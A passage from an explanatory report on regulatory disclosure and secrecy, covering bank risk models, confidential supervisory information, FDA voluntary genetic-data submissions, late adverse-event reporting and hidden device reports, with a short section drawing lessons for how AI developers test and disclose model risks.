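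Begley and colleagues also found that banks reported a higher value-at-risk when markets had been volatile over the past year, but the increase was smaller at banks with low equity. This difference was only marginally significant when they measured volatility over one year and slightly clearer over two.

If the rules allow several methods, a supervisor can't punish a bank merely for picking the one that gives the lowest estimate. But it can allow fewer methods, and the later Basel III rules limit both banks' discretion over their models and how far the models can reduce required capital. A supervisor can also compare banks. Begley and colleagues suggest using the average number of violations across all banks in a quarter as a baseline, so that a bank isn't blamed for a shock that surprised everyone. But Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect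 other banks to report.

### When a supervisor gains by seeing less

The German interest rates suggest that some banks had a better estimate of risk than the one they reported. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) show in *Regulating a Model* that trying to prevent this by giving the supervisor access to every model can backfire, even if access costs nothing, because a bank that has to share all its models may build less informative ones.

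In their example, a bank owes $1 to its creditors and has $1 in cash plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success and the value of the other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in, and at first nobody knows which.

| State | Chance of success | Other assets | Value of the project | Gain to shareholders |
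|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The project's value is its expected payoff minus its $1 cost. The supervisor cares about shareholders and creditors together, so it wants the bank to invest only in state 4. The bank cares only about its shareholders, who also gain in state 2. In that state, the project loses $0.20 on average. But it fails 60% of the time, and the creditors then get assets worth $0.30 instead of the $1 they are owed. Their expected loss is 0.6 × $0.70 = $0.42, so the shareholders gain $0.42 − $0.20 = $0.22. In state 3, the bank's other assets are worth more, so creditors would bear less of the loss and the shareholders would rather not invest.

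The bank can build a precise model that reveals the state, or a coarse one that reveals only whether the state is 1. The supervisor can't choose which model the bank builds, but it can block the investment based on what it sees.

Suppose first that the supervisor sees every model. If the bank builds the precise model, the supervisor allows the project only in state 4, and the shareholders' expected gain is 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15. If the bank builds only the coarse model, the supervisor blocks the project in state 1 but allows it in the other three states, because its average value across them is positive. The shareholders' expected gain is then (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = 0.185. The bank therefore chooses the coarse model, and the total surplus for shareholders and creditors is (−0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.05.

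If the supervisor sees only what the bank chooses to show, the bank shows the coarse model and keeps the precise one private. The supervisor still allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, but the bank now knows when it is in state 3 and doesn't invest then. The shareholders' expected gain rises to 0.205, and the total surplus doubles to 0.10. The creditors also do better, as their expected loss falls from 0.135 to 0.105. The supervisor would prefer that the bank build the precise model and share it, which would raise the surplus to 0.15, but the bank won't build the model if it has to share it.

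In the full version of the model, the supervisor can also look only some of the time, by committing in advance to a probability of discovering everything the bank has. With the numbers above, the bank still builds the precise model if that probability is below about 36%. Just under that level, the surplus is about 0.118, which is higher than if the supervisor always looked or never did.

### When full monitoring is still best

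Full monitoring works well when the bank itself has a strong use for the information. If the bank in the example owes $0.80 instead of $1, its shareholders bear more of the losses from a bad project. The precise model is then worth 0.15 to them even if the supervisor sees it, while the coarse one is worth 0.125. The bank therefore builds the precise model, and the supervisor should monitor fully and get the full surplus of 0.15.

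Full monitoring is also best when the bank gains very little from the information. To get such a bank to build a finer model, the supervisor would have to promise to look so rarely that it would learn almost nothing from what the bank found, so it does better to look at everything and accept the coarser model. Limited monitoring is better only between these extremes. A supervisor may find it hard to tell where a bank falls, because this depends on the bank's debts, its other assets and the quality of its projects.

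The formal model has no penalties, but Leitner and Yilmaz discuss two kinds informally. If the supervisor penalised a bank whenever its project failed, the bank would have more reason to find out the risks, but it might turn down some good projects. If the supervisor penalised only banks that knew a project was bad, a bank would be less willing to knowingly invest in one. But its models could then become evidence against it, so it might choose to know less. High penalties of this second kind would help or harm in roughly the same circumstances as full monitoring.

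The result also depends on the assumption that the supervisor can commit to how often it will look, but not to blocking a project that seems worthwhile on the evidence it has. If it could commit to refusing every request that came without the precise model, the bank in the example would build and share that model, because a gain of 0.15 is better than no gain. That threat isn't credible here, because the supervisor would be turning down projects that are good on average.

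The bank also can't build models that group good and bad states together while leaving out the ones in between. If it could build a model that revealed only whether the state was one of 2 and 4, without revealing which, it could show that model to the supervisor, invest exactly when it wanted to, and have no use for a private model.

### The lesson for AI evaluation

AI developers face a similar choice when they test their own models. Suppose a developer can run either a quick test that only rules out the most dangerous models or a long investigation that shows exactly what a model might do wrong. If the supervisor sees all results and can block the model's release, the developer may prefer the quick test. Giving the supervisor full access to results may therefore lead developers to learn less about their models' risks, much as a duty to disclose can discourage product testing.

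How much this matters depends on what the developer would do with a finding it kept private. Some flaws hurt the developer as well as the public. If a coding assistant deletes customers' files, the developer will lose those customers, so it has good reason to fix the flaw without being told to, as in state 3, where private knowledge prevents a bad investment. Other flaws mostly hurt outsiders. If a model helps strangers write malicious software, the developer may keep most of the revenue while others bear most of the damage, as in state 2. Letting the developer keep its results private does little good in that case, because it may release the model anyway.

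A supervisor that can impose tests, unlike the one in the banking model, avoids this dilemma only for dangers it already understands. The dilemma remains for open-ended investigations that might find new dangers, and these are the investigations that full access is most likely to discourage.

Checking a developer's estimates afterwards is also harder than checking a bank's. A trading desk produces a result every day to compare with the bank's estimates, but a developer might estimate the chance of a serious accident at 1% a year. If the true figure were 5%, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten years without an accident, which would make the estimate look accurate.

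Independent testing may help with both problems. Leitner and Yilmaz find that banks produce more information of their own when public information is better. In the four-state example, suppose everyone can see whether the bank's other assets are worth only 0.3. The supervisor then blocks the project in states 1 and 2 whatever the bank shows it. In the other two states, the precise model is worth 0.15 to the shareholders and remaining ignorant is worth only 0.13, so the bank builds the precise model even though the supervisor will see it. Similarly, if an outside laboratory has shown that an AI model can write malicious software, its developer has less to gain from avoiding its own tests.

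## Confidential supervisory information in US banking

Besides risk estimates, US bank examiners see internal audits, loan files and board minutes. They also interview staff and send the bank their criticisms, and almost none of this becomes public. The agencies defend the secrecy mainly by arguing that banks would otherwise tell them less. If they are right, a similar promise of confidentiality might get firms in other industries to tell supervisors about their AI use, but there is little direct evidence either way.

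### What the law keeps secret

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each has its own secrecy rules. The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information, in the eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, covers nonpublic information that the agency creates or obtains while supervising or investigating a firm, and anything derived from that information. This includes examination reports, supervisory letters, requests for documents and assessments of the bank. The best-known assessment is the CAMELS rating, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The overall grade runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure.

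The definition excludes final enforcement orders that the law requires the agency to publish. It also excludes a bank's copies of documents that the bank wrote for its own business, as long as they reveal nothing confidential about the supervision. The agency's copies of those documents are still confidential.

Confidential supervisory information belongs to the agency even when the bank holds it. The ownership rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 261.20*, bars anyone who has the information from disclosing it without written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel, unless an exception applies. A bank therefore can't tell its shareholders about a bad rating or advertise a good one. But under the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), it doesn't need prior approval to show the information to consultants, contractors and other service providers.

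The OCC also requires prior approval, with some exceptions. According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), its current rule suggests that unauthorised disclosure could bring criminal penalties.

### Protection in lawsuits

Someone who sues a bank may ask the court for the bank's examination records. No federal statute fully covers such requests, so federal courts developed the bank examination privilege, which protects examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations. A court can still order disclosure if the person suing shows "good cause", meaning a strong enough need for the information.

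*Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, a legal article, describes two weaknesses. First, only the regulator can claim the privilege, so a bank can't defend it without the regulator's support. Second, judges created the privilege and Congress never wrote it into law, so in federal court it applies only to cases decided under federal law. For state-law claims, the court uses that state's rules, even for records that belong to a federal agency. Protection for examination records ranges from strict in Delaware to none in some states. In 2015, a federal court in Kentucky held that FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records had no protection because Kentucky law gave them none. The court vacated the ruling after the case settled.

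A separate statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), covers documents that are already privileged, such as a lawyer's advice. Suppose a bank's lawyer sends an email warning that a credit model may discriminate. If the bank shows the email to an examiner, a plaintiff might argue that the bank has given up its right to keep it secret. But under the statute, giving information to a bank supervisor "shall not be construed as waiving, destroying, or otherwise affecting any privilege" (quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do with It*). Firms in other industries often lack this protection.

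The statute doesn't make an unprivileged document privileged. If a bank engineer wrote the same warning without a lawyer's involvement, a plaintiff could probably obtain it from the bank.

### From examiner to board

Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to approve small-business loans. In March its validation team reports in a memo that the model underestimates how often restaurants default. In May an examiner asks for the team's recent work, reads the memo and finds that the bank has kept using the model unchanged.

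The examiner discusses the problem with the bank's managers and then with colleagues at the agency. If the colleagues consider it serious enough, the agency sends the bank a formal notice called a "matter requiring attention". The bank's directors discuss the notice at their next meeting and tell managers to correct the model. Examiners later check the correction. If the bank does too little, the agency can lower its rating or issue a formal order.

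| Document | Is it confidential supervisory information? |
|---|---|
| The validation memo in the bank's files | No |
| The examiner's copy of the memo | Yes |
| The examiner's request and the agency's notice | Yes |
| Board minutes about the notice | Only the parts that would reveal it |
| The bank's rating | Yes |
| A final enforcement order | No, because the agency must publish it |

Investors and borrowers would learn about the faulty model from the agency only if the case reached the last row.

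The first row matters most for the bank's incentives. The rules protect the bank's conversation with its examiner, but a plaintiff who sues over a rejected loan can still ask the bank for the memo. A bank that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason not to write the memo, just as the lawyers told cyberattack investigators not to produce written reports.

### Does secrecy make banks candid?

In its 2026 bulletin, the OCC calls confidentiality necessary for the candid exchange of information that makes supervision effective. The argument is that a bank will admit a weakness more readily if rivals, plaintiffs and depositors won't hear about it. Depositors matter especially, because a bank can fail if too many withdraw their money at once.

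The economist Edward Prescott formalised the argument in 2008. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) summarises it as saying that bankers may have more reason to distort what they tell supervisors if the information will become public. But Prescott also assumed that banks have reason to mislead supervisors even under secrecy, so supervisors still need penalties. Secrecy prevents harm from leaks, but an examiner who hears a bank admit a problem can still lower its rating or restrict its business. Banks with little capital understated their risk even in estimates they gave supervisors in confidence.

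The best evidence on what examinations add comes from *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002; journal version 2003). US banks file public financial reports every quarter. Gunther and Moore compared the original figures in 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998 with the same figures as of May 2000, after any corrections. They focused on loan-loss provisions, the expense a bank records when it expects borrowers not to repay. A bank that records too little overstates its profit and capital.

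Of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter of the following year, 2.7% later raised their provisions for the year just ended, compared with 0.7% of banks that had no examination that year. The examined banks were also more likely to lower their reported capital (6.3% compared with 2.8%). Among banks whose ratings examiners cut in that quarter, 18.2% lowered their reported capital.

Examiners may visit troubled banks sooner, and troubled banks may correct their reports more often even without an examination. Gunther and Moore used the examination calendar to account for this. Agencies had to examine each bank at least every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and rating. A bank near its deadline was therefore more likely to be examined, but the deadline gave it no other reason to correct an old report. Using only this variation in timing, they estimated that an examination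 in the first half of the year made an upward correction 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points more likely. This is a large effect, because only 1.3% of all the reports had such a correction.

The corrections were also large. At banks that had an early examination and raised their provisions, the average increase was more than 0.6% of assets, or over $6 million for a bank with $1 billion in assets. The effect held among banks with good ratings, which supervisors visit less often and monitor mainly through the reports. But a correction doesn't show that anyone hid a loss. An earlier article, *Financial statements and reality*, concluded that banks with emerging difficulties often underreport those difficulties "intentionally or not".

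Similarly, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used differences in how strict supervisors were during the global financial crisis and found that stricter supervision caused banks to recognise more losses.

### When enforcement orders became public

Researchers have studied secrecy itself using a law that Congress passed in August 1989, after a wave of savings and loan failures. The law required bank regulators to publish their final enforcement orders. The FDIC had proposed publication in 1985, but banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported it.

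*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders from before and after the change. The earlier orders were hard to find because they had been secret. An earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), identified them from the notices regulators published when they lifted old orders after 1989, which named the bank and gave the order's original date. This method misses every order that ended before the law passed, so for the earlier period the draft used only the four years before 1989.

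After the 1989 change, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on publicly visible signals, such as the share of a bank's loans in trouble. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Before 1989, a bank with many bad assets (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (at the 25th). Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely. The orders also became 46% longer and contained more boilerplate.

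In the 2019 draft, deposits at banks with orders also fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to the period of secrecy, and deposits above the insurance limit fell substantially. Chicago Booth reports that capital ratios improved at banks under public orders, but that these banks were 36% to 45% more likely to fail, and those that failed did so almost nine months sooner. The sample from before 1989 leaves out orders that ended quickly, which could exaggerate the difference in time to failure.

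The 1989 law came during a banking crisis, and the reforms of that period also strengthened regulators' powers. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021), a working paper, tested several other explanations, including the crisis, and its results held. Orders also increased more in counties where more newspapers circulated. The new powers applied everywhere, so this difference suggests that publicity was a cause.

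Neither Gunther and Moore nor Kleymenova and Tomy separate the effect of secrecy on banks' candour from the effect of examiners' power to inspect. All the examinations in the first study were confidential, and its result would be the same whether bankers disclosed the bad loans or examiners found them in the files. The second study covers a change in secrecy, but only for final orders. Examination reports and ratings remained secret after 1989, and the study measures what regulators did but has no record of what banks told them.

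Examiners may have relied more on public signals because banks had become less forthcoming, leaving them little else to use. Alternatively, regulators may have expected criticism and so preferred to act on numbers that anyone could check.

An agency could run a better test with its own files. States differ in how well they protect examination records in court, so the agency could compare across states how many problems similar banks report before examiners find them. If secrecy matters much, banks in states with weak protection should report fewer. The comparison would be easiest to interpret for small banks that operate in only one state.

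### Silicon Valley Bank and the case against secrecy

Secrecy also protects supervisors from criticism. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, failed in March 2023 after its bonds lost value and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew. When they did identify problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, and investors had not seen any of them.

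In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt use the case to argue that supervisors should publish parts of banks' ratings. They cite an estimate that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022, and ask why supervisors hadn't worked this out from its financial reports. Because the important facts were already in those reports, the bank's failure is weak evidence about candour.

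Mehran and Spatt think supervisors are slow to lower ratings because they fear being wrong and expect the bank's managers to object. If ratings were public, analysts would notice a late downgrade and regulators would have to explain it. Regulators acted sooner once outsiders could see their orders under the 1989 law, which supports this argument. But Mehran and Spatt concede that publishing the assessments of Silicon Valley Bank probably wouldn't have saved it, because the assessments were inadequate. Investors might have learned more from the list of open findings than from the rating.

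The Federal Reserve's enforcement actions fell from an average of 81 a year in 2017 to 2019 to 42 a year in 2023 to 2025, according to a count by Brookings researchers reported in Banking Dive. Outsiders can count the orders that regulators publish, but they cannot tell whether confidential criticism rose to make up the difference.

The main objection to publishing ratings is that a bad one could start a run. Mehran and Spatt call this fear a likely myth, and point to two leaks of supervisory information in 2023 and 2024 that caused no runs. One revealed that the OCC had rated 11 of 22 large banks only "fair" at managing operational risk, but depositors couldn't tell from that count which banks to leave. The fall in deposits after 1989 is better evidence because those orders named the bank. It suggests that the danger is real but that most depositors stay, although money can leave a bank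 much faster today.

A faster failure isn't always worse for the public. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision led to quicker closures and lower costs for the FDIC, though it could also reduce lending. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York version of *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025) also reports that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. If so, Silicon Valley Bank was unusual, and investors would learn a lot from seeing ratings, but depositors would also have a better reason to run.

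### Changes in 2026

The FDIC and the OCC proposed this summer to relax their rules on confidential supervisory information. Banks could generally share this information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking for approval each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The OCC's version would require service providers to be based in the United States and sign confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). A bank that bought its faulty credit model from a vendor could then show the vendor exactly what the examiner had criticised, which could make the model easier to fix.

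The OCC would also remove its rule's references to criminal penalties, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that heightened confidentiality could end after 25 years. This would help historians and probably wouldn't make bankers much less candid, since few of them worry about what the public will read in 25 years. Comments on both proposals were due on October 5, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

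Banks also worry that hackers will steal what they give their supervisors. According to the FDIC, the three agencies promised in July to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material data breach that involved its confidential information. Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, while a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report their own serious breaches.

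On August 27, the OCC and FDIC also finalised standards that tell examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The standards give less weight to concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner could probably still object to a credit model that was losing the bank a lot of money. It may be harder to object that nobody had validated the model, although validation is how a bank would discover the losses early.

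The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that banks have asked regulators to go further by tightening limits on rating downgrades, and have suggested dropping the management rating altogether. An examiner would most naturally use that rating to record that a bank's directors had ignored a warning about its AI.

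## Drug companies and the FDA

Secrecy rules in banking limit who hears what a supervisor learns, but the supervisor can still act on it. By contrast, in 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, invited drug companies to send in data on a new technology and promised not to use those data in its decisions. This addressed the risk that a supervisor might restrict whatever it finds out about. The usual remedies barely reduce that risk.

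### Genetic data the FDA agreed not to use

The technology was pharmacogenomics, the use of genetic tests to study how patients respond to drugs. For example, people with some gene variants break down certain drugs slowly and may need a different dose. A company can look for such effects in samples from its trials, but companies were reluctant to do so while developing a drug under FDA oversight.

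The FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005), a guidance document for the industry, describes their reasons. Companies feared that the agency would ask new questions about a drug because of preliminary genetic findings, demand more studies, or approve the drug for fewer patients. They also doubted that the FDA had enough experts to interpret the results. Suppose a trial shows that a drug works, but an exploratory genetic analysis suggests that half the patients didn't benefit. That finding may be due to chance, but the company could lose half its market or have to run another long trial, risks it would have avoided by not running the analysis.

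The FDA responded by sorting genetic results according to how well scientists understood them and what the company did with them. During development, a company had to submit results if it used them to run a trial, such as to choose patients or doses, or if it relied on them to argue for the drug. It also had to submit results from tests whose meaning experts widely accepted. Submitting other exploratory results was voluntary, and the FDA promised not to base regulatory decisions on them. When the company later applied to sell the drug, it needed to include only a synopsis of its exploratory studies, so the FDA would learn that a study existed even if the company kept the details to itself.

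A separate team, the Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group, examined the voluntary data. The FDA (2005) also set up a procedure to stop those data from affecting its review of required submissions. But the staff reviewing a drug could consult the same group about genetic data in the company's application, so someone who had seen a company's voluntary results might later advise on whether its drug was safe.

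The promise also covered only weak evidence. Suppose a company finds in one trial that patients with a certain gene variant seem more likely to suffer liver damage. It can submit this finding voluntarily and hear what the FDA's experts think. But if a second trial shows the same pattern, the company may have to submit the evidence to the drug's own file, where reviewers can act on it. A company that fears this still has a reason not to look for the pattern in the second trial. The document was also only guidance, so it didn't legally bind the FDA.

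In return for their data, companies got an informal meeting with the FDA's genetics experts and an early idea of how the agency might judge such evidence. The FDA had promised not to act on the data, but it wanted them because its reviewers needed practice. They would soon face drug applications that depended on genetic tests. The promise was narrower than the protection that aviation authorities offer pilots who report their own mistakes, because it did not protect companies that had broken a rule.

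Some companies shared data even earlier. *Workgroup Report* (Leighton, Brown and colleagues, 2005) describes how several companies gave genetic studies to the FDA to train its reviewers. None of the studies concerned an active drug application, so the companies risked little by sharing them.

The FDA later opened the voluntary programme to other kinds of molecular data, according to *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies*. The FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2007), a companion to the original guidance, drew on the agency's experience with voluntary submissions. Companies did take part, but this doesn't show that the promise persuaded them. Even many submissions would be weak evidence of that, because companies could send only the results that made their drugs look good. The programme also didn't settle what companies had to submit. *Scientific Challenges and Implementation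 Barriers to Translation of Pharmacogenomics in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports continuing questions about which genetic data the FDA needed and when. The agency has since drafted new guidance to replace the 2005 document, according to *The emergence, implementation, and future growth of pharmacogenomics in psychiatry*.

### Factory monitoring

Drug manufacturers had a similar worry about their factories. Process analytical technology uses sensors to measure a drug during production, which can reveal variation that the usual tests on finished batches miss. A manufacturer trying a new sensor might discover that a product with a perfect record is less uniform than anyone thought. An inspector could then ask about the variation, even though patients are no worse off than before.

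The FDA's 2004 guidance on the technology therefore gave manufacturers some room to experiment. Inspectors would not normally look at data from experimental monitoring, so companies could keep the results to themselves. With genetic data, by contrast, companies handed over results and the FDA agreed not to use them. The supervisor learns less when firms keep their results, but the firms may learn more. In Leitner and Yilmaz's model, banks build better risk models when they can keep some of the models private.

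Without such protection, a manufacturer can avoid the new method or use it without telling the FDA. Ciurczak, a specialist in infrared analysis, described the first response to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2011). He said manufacturers feared what the monitoring would show about their processes: "They'd rather shoot craps and hope nothing shows up." They were also wary of having to document new technology to regulators, as they had been with a laboratory technique in the 1970s. This was seven years after the FDA's guidance, so the agency's restraint had evidently not reassured everyone.

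Fear of the FDA is only part of the explanation. Automation World's *Pharma Industry Sees Process Innovation at Last* reports that US drug companies had left process control unused for 20 years and were more accustomed to waste than to new technology. In a survey of 434 people in the industry by Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2008), nearly 58% were considering the monitoring technology for new processes and 42.6% for existing ones. The difference could reflect manufacturers' worry about finding faults in products they already sold, but designing sensors into a new production line is also usually cheaper than adding them to an old one.

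### Late reports of harm

When a company learns that one of its drugs may have caused a side effect that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, it must tell the FDA within 15 days. Serious side effects include those that lead to death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect.

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, checked how often companies met the deadline, using 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between 2004 and June 2014, according to MDedge. Of these, 9.94% were late. The 160,383 late reports included 40,464 about patients who had died, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). The longer a report was overdue, the more often it involved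 a death, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Marinovic taught.

Delays concentrated on the most damaging news look more deliberate, because companies that were merely disorganised would probably be equally late with every kind of report. But Ma and colleagues point out that companies may spend extra time verifying deaths. Although the rule doesn't allow for this, a company that breaks it for that reason isn't trying to hide anything.

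The study can't count reports that companies never sent. It also misses cases that a company wrongly classified as minor, and the FDA has accused manufacturers of such misclassification in warning letters. Ma and colleagues therefore thought their figure was probably too low, according to Healio (2015). Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for failing to report on time. She suggested that the FDA consider revoking a drug's approval or suspending its sales. Either would be a heavy penalty, but companies might doubt that the FDA would take a drug away from patients who need it, so the threat of a fine would be more credible.

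Makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction. In 2025, researchers writing in the medical journal *The BMJ* examined 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, which the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

| When the report arrived | Number | Share |
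|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes the last row, as does the statement in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) that nearly a third were "not demonstrably submitted" on time. The researchers could show that 600,497 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. The reports without usable dates are still a problem, because nobody can check whether a company met the deadline if it leaves out the date.

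With devices, the most serious reports were the least likely to be late, which is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. In the published counts, 7.4% of death reports were late, compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Device makers have twice as long to report as drug companies, which may give them enough time to verify a death. If so, this supports the innocent explanation for the drug companies' delays, although the two industries differ in many other ways.

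Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late device reports, so a supervisor could fix much of the problem by investigating a few companies. It would also be worth finding out why these companies were late, which the researchers couldn't determine. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers recommended that the FDA send warning letters and follow up with enforcement, because companies may otherwise think it tolerates lateness. MedTech Dive also mentions Philips, which in 2021 recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators whose foam was breaking down. Journalists found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports of harm before it notified the FDA.

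### Reports that doctors couldn't see

A company can report everything to its supervisor and still leave the people at risk uninformed. For about two decades, under a programme called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some device makers report known problems to it in a form that doctors couldn't see. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* brought the programme to wide attention in 2019.

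The FDA's reporting exemptions for device manufacturers began as a way to reduce paperwork. After scandals over underreporting, new rules allowed criminal penalties for device companies, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month for about 15 staff to review. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". The agency therefore let some manufacturers send a regular spreadsheet of familiar problems, so that reviewers could look for sudden increases. Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 such exemptions from 1997.

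The spreadsheets were not included in MAUDE, the public database where doctors and engineers look for problems with devices. Companies used them to report at least 1.1 million incidents between 2016 and early 2019. Deaths generally had to go into the public database, but serious injuries did not. Even Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the FDA's public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 out of public view. From 2011 to 2018, more than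 half of nearly 110,000 reports were hidden, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

Secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, a leading stapler maker, used the exemption until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had never done so. Because more of Medtronic's stapler failures were hidden, a surgeon comparing the two companies in the public database could have concluded that Medtronic's staplers were safer. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to show doctors.

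Little evidence suggests that secrecy made companies more candid. According to Kessler, the surge in reports came after the threat of criminal penalties and before the exemptions. Medtronic also kept reporting after its exemption ended. Its public reports of problems with staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, roughly the increase one would expect if it had started filing its hidden reports publicly. The match may be partly coincidence, because the hidden reports came from a different year and the database counts staples and staplers separately.

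The FDA was also slow to act on the reports it had. It still had staplers in its lowest risk category, along with tongue depressors, when journalists exposed the programme. It began a safety review soon afterwards and had reclassified the staplers by October 2021. Outside attention may have prompted the supervisor to act, as with the enforcement orders against banks that became public in 1989.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released 5.7 million hidden reports. Under its replacement, companies can still summarise certain malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries go into the public database and cannot cover deaths or serious injuries. The new programme keeps most of the savings in paperwork, so the FDA could have achieved them without secrecy.

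### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

All these reporting duties apply only to harm a company knows about. As the first section described, Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose product risks can lead companies to test less. A simplified version of their model shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a product causes either $2 or $6 of harm per unit, with equal probability, and the company can pay for a test to find out which. Consumers lower the price they will pay by the harm they expect. With a simple demand curve, the company's profit in millions of dollars is (10 − h)² ÷ 4, where h is the expected harm per unit in dollars. The company earns $16 million if consumers know the harm is $2, and $4 million if they know it is $6.

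If companies must disclose their test results and they obey, consumers conclude that a silent company didn't test. They expect the average harm of $4, and the company earns 9 million. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent company may instead be hiding a bad result. Suppose two-thirds of companies test and half of those get bad results. Then half of silent companies are hiding bad results, so consumers expect $5 of harm from a silent company, which earns 6.25 million.

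| Company's profit ($ million) | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 9 | 6.25 |
| Test shows low harm | 16 | 16 |
| Test shows high harm | 4 | 6.25 |
| Average with a test | 10 | 11.125 |
| Most it would pay for the test | 1 | 4.875 |

A company should therefore buy a $1.5 million test only if disclosure is voluntary, even though the test would benefit society under either rule. Polinsky and Shavell show that with this kind of demand curve, the information is worth twice as much to society as to a company that must disclose it, so its value to society here is $2 million.

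Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is voluntary, companies with bad results keep quiet, so consumers buy too many dangerous products. When it is mandatory, consumers get all the information that companies have, but companies have less of it.

The drug companies' reluctance to run genetic tests looks like the same effect, with the FDA in place of consumers. A bad result may hurt a company even more here, because the FDA can refuse to approve the product. The voluntary programme was an attempt to make exploratory tests worth running again.

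A company that must compensate everyone its product harms doesn't face this problem and may even gain by disclosing bad news. If a drug causes fewer side effects when patients take it with food, a company that pays for those side effects will want patients to know.

### When a duty to test helps

If a supervisor requires a test, a duty to disclose no longer discourages firms from running it, but the supervisor has to know which test to require. US rules require mattress manufacturers to test whether their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic, so a manufacturer that suspects it is can still avoid finding out.

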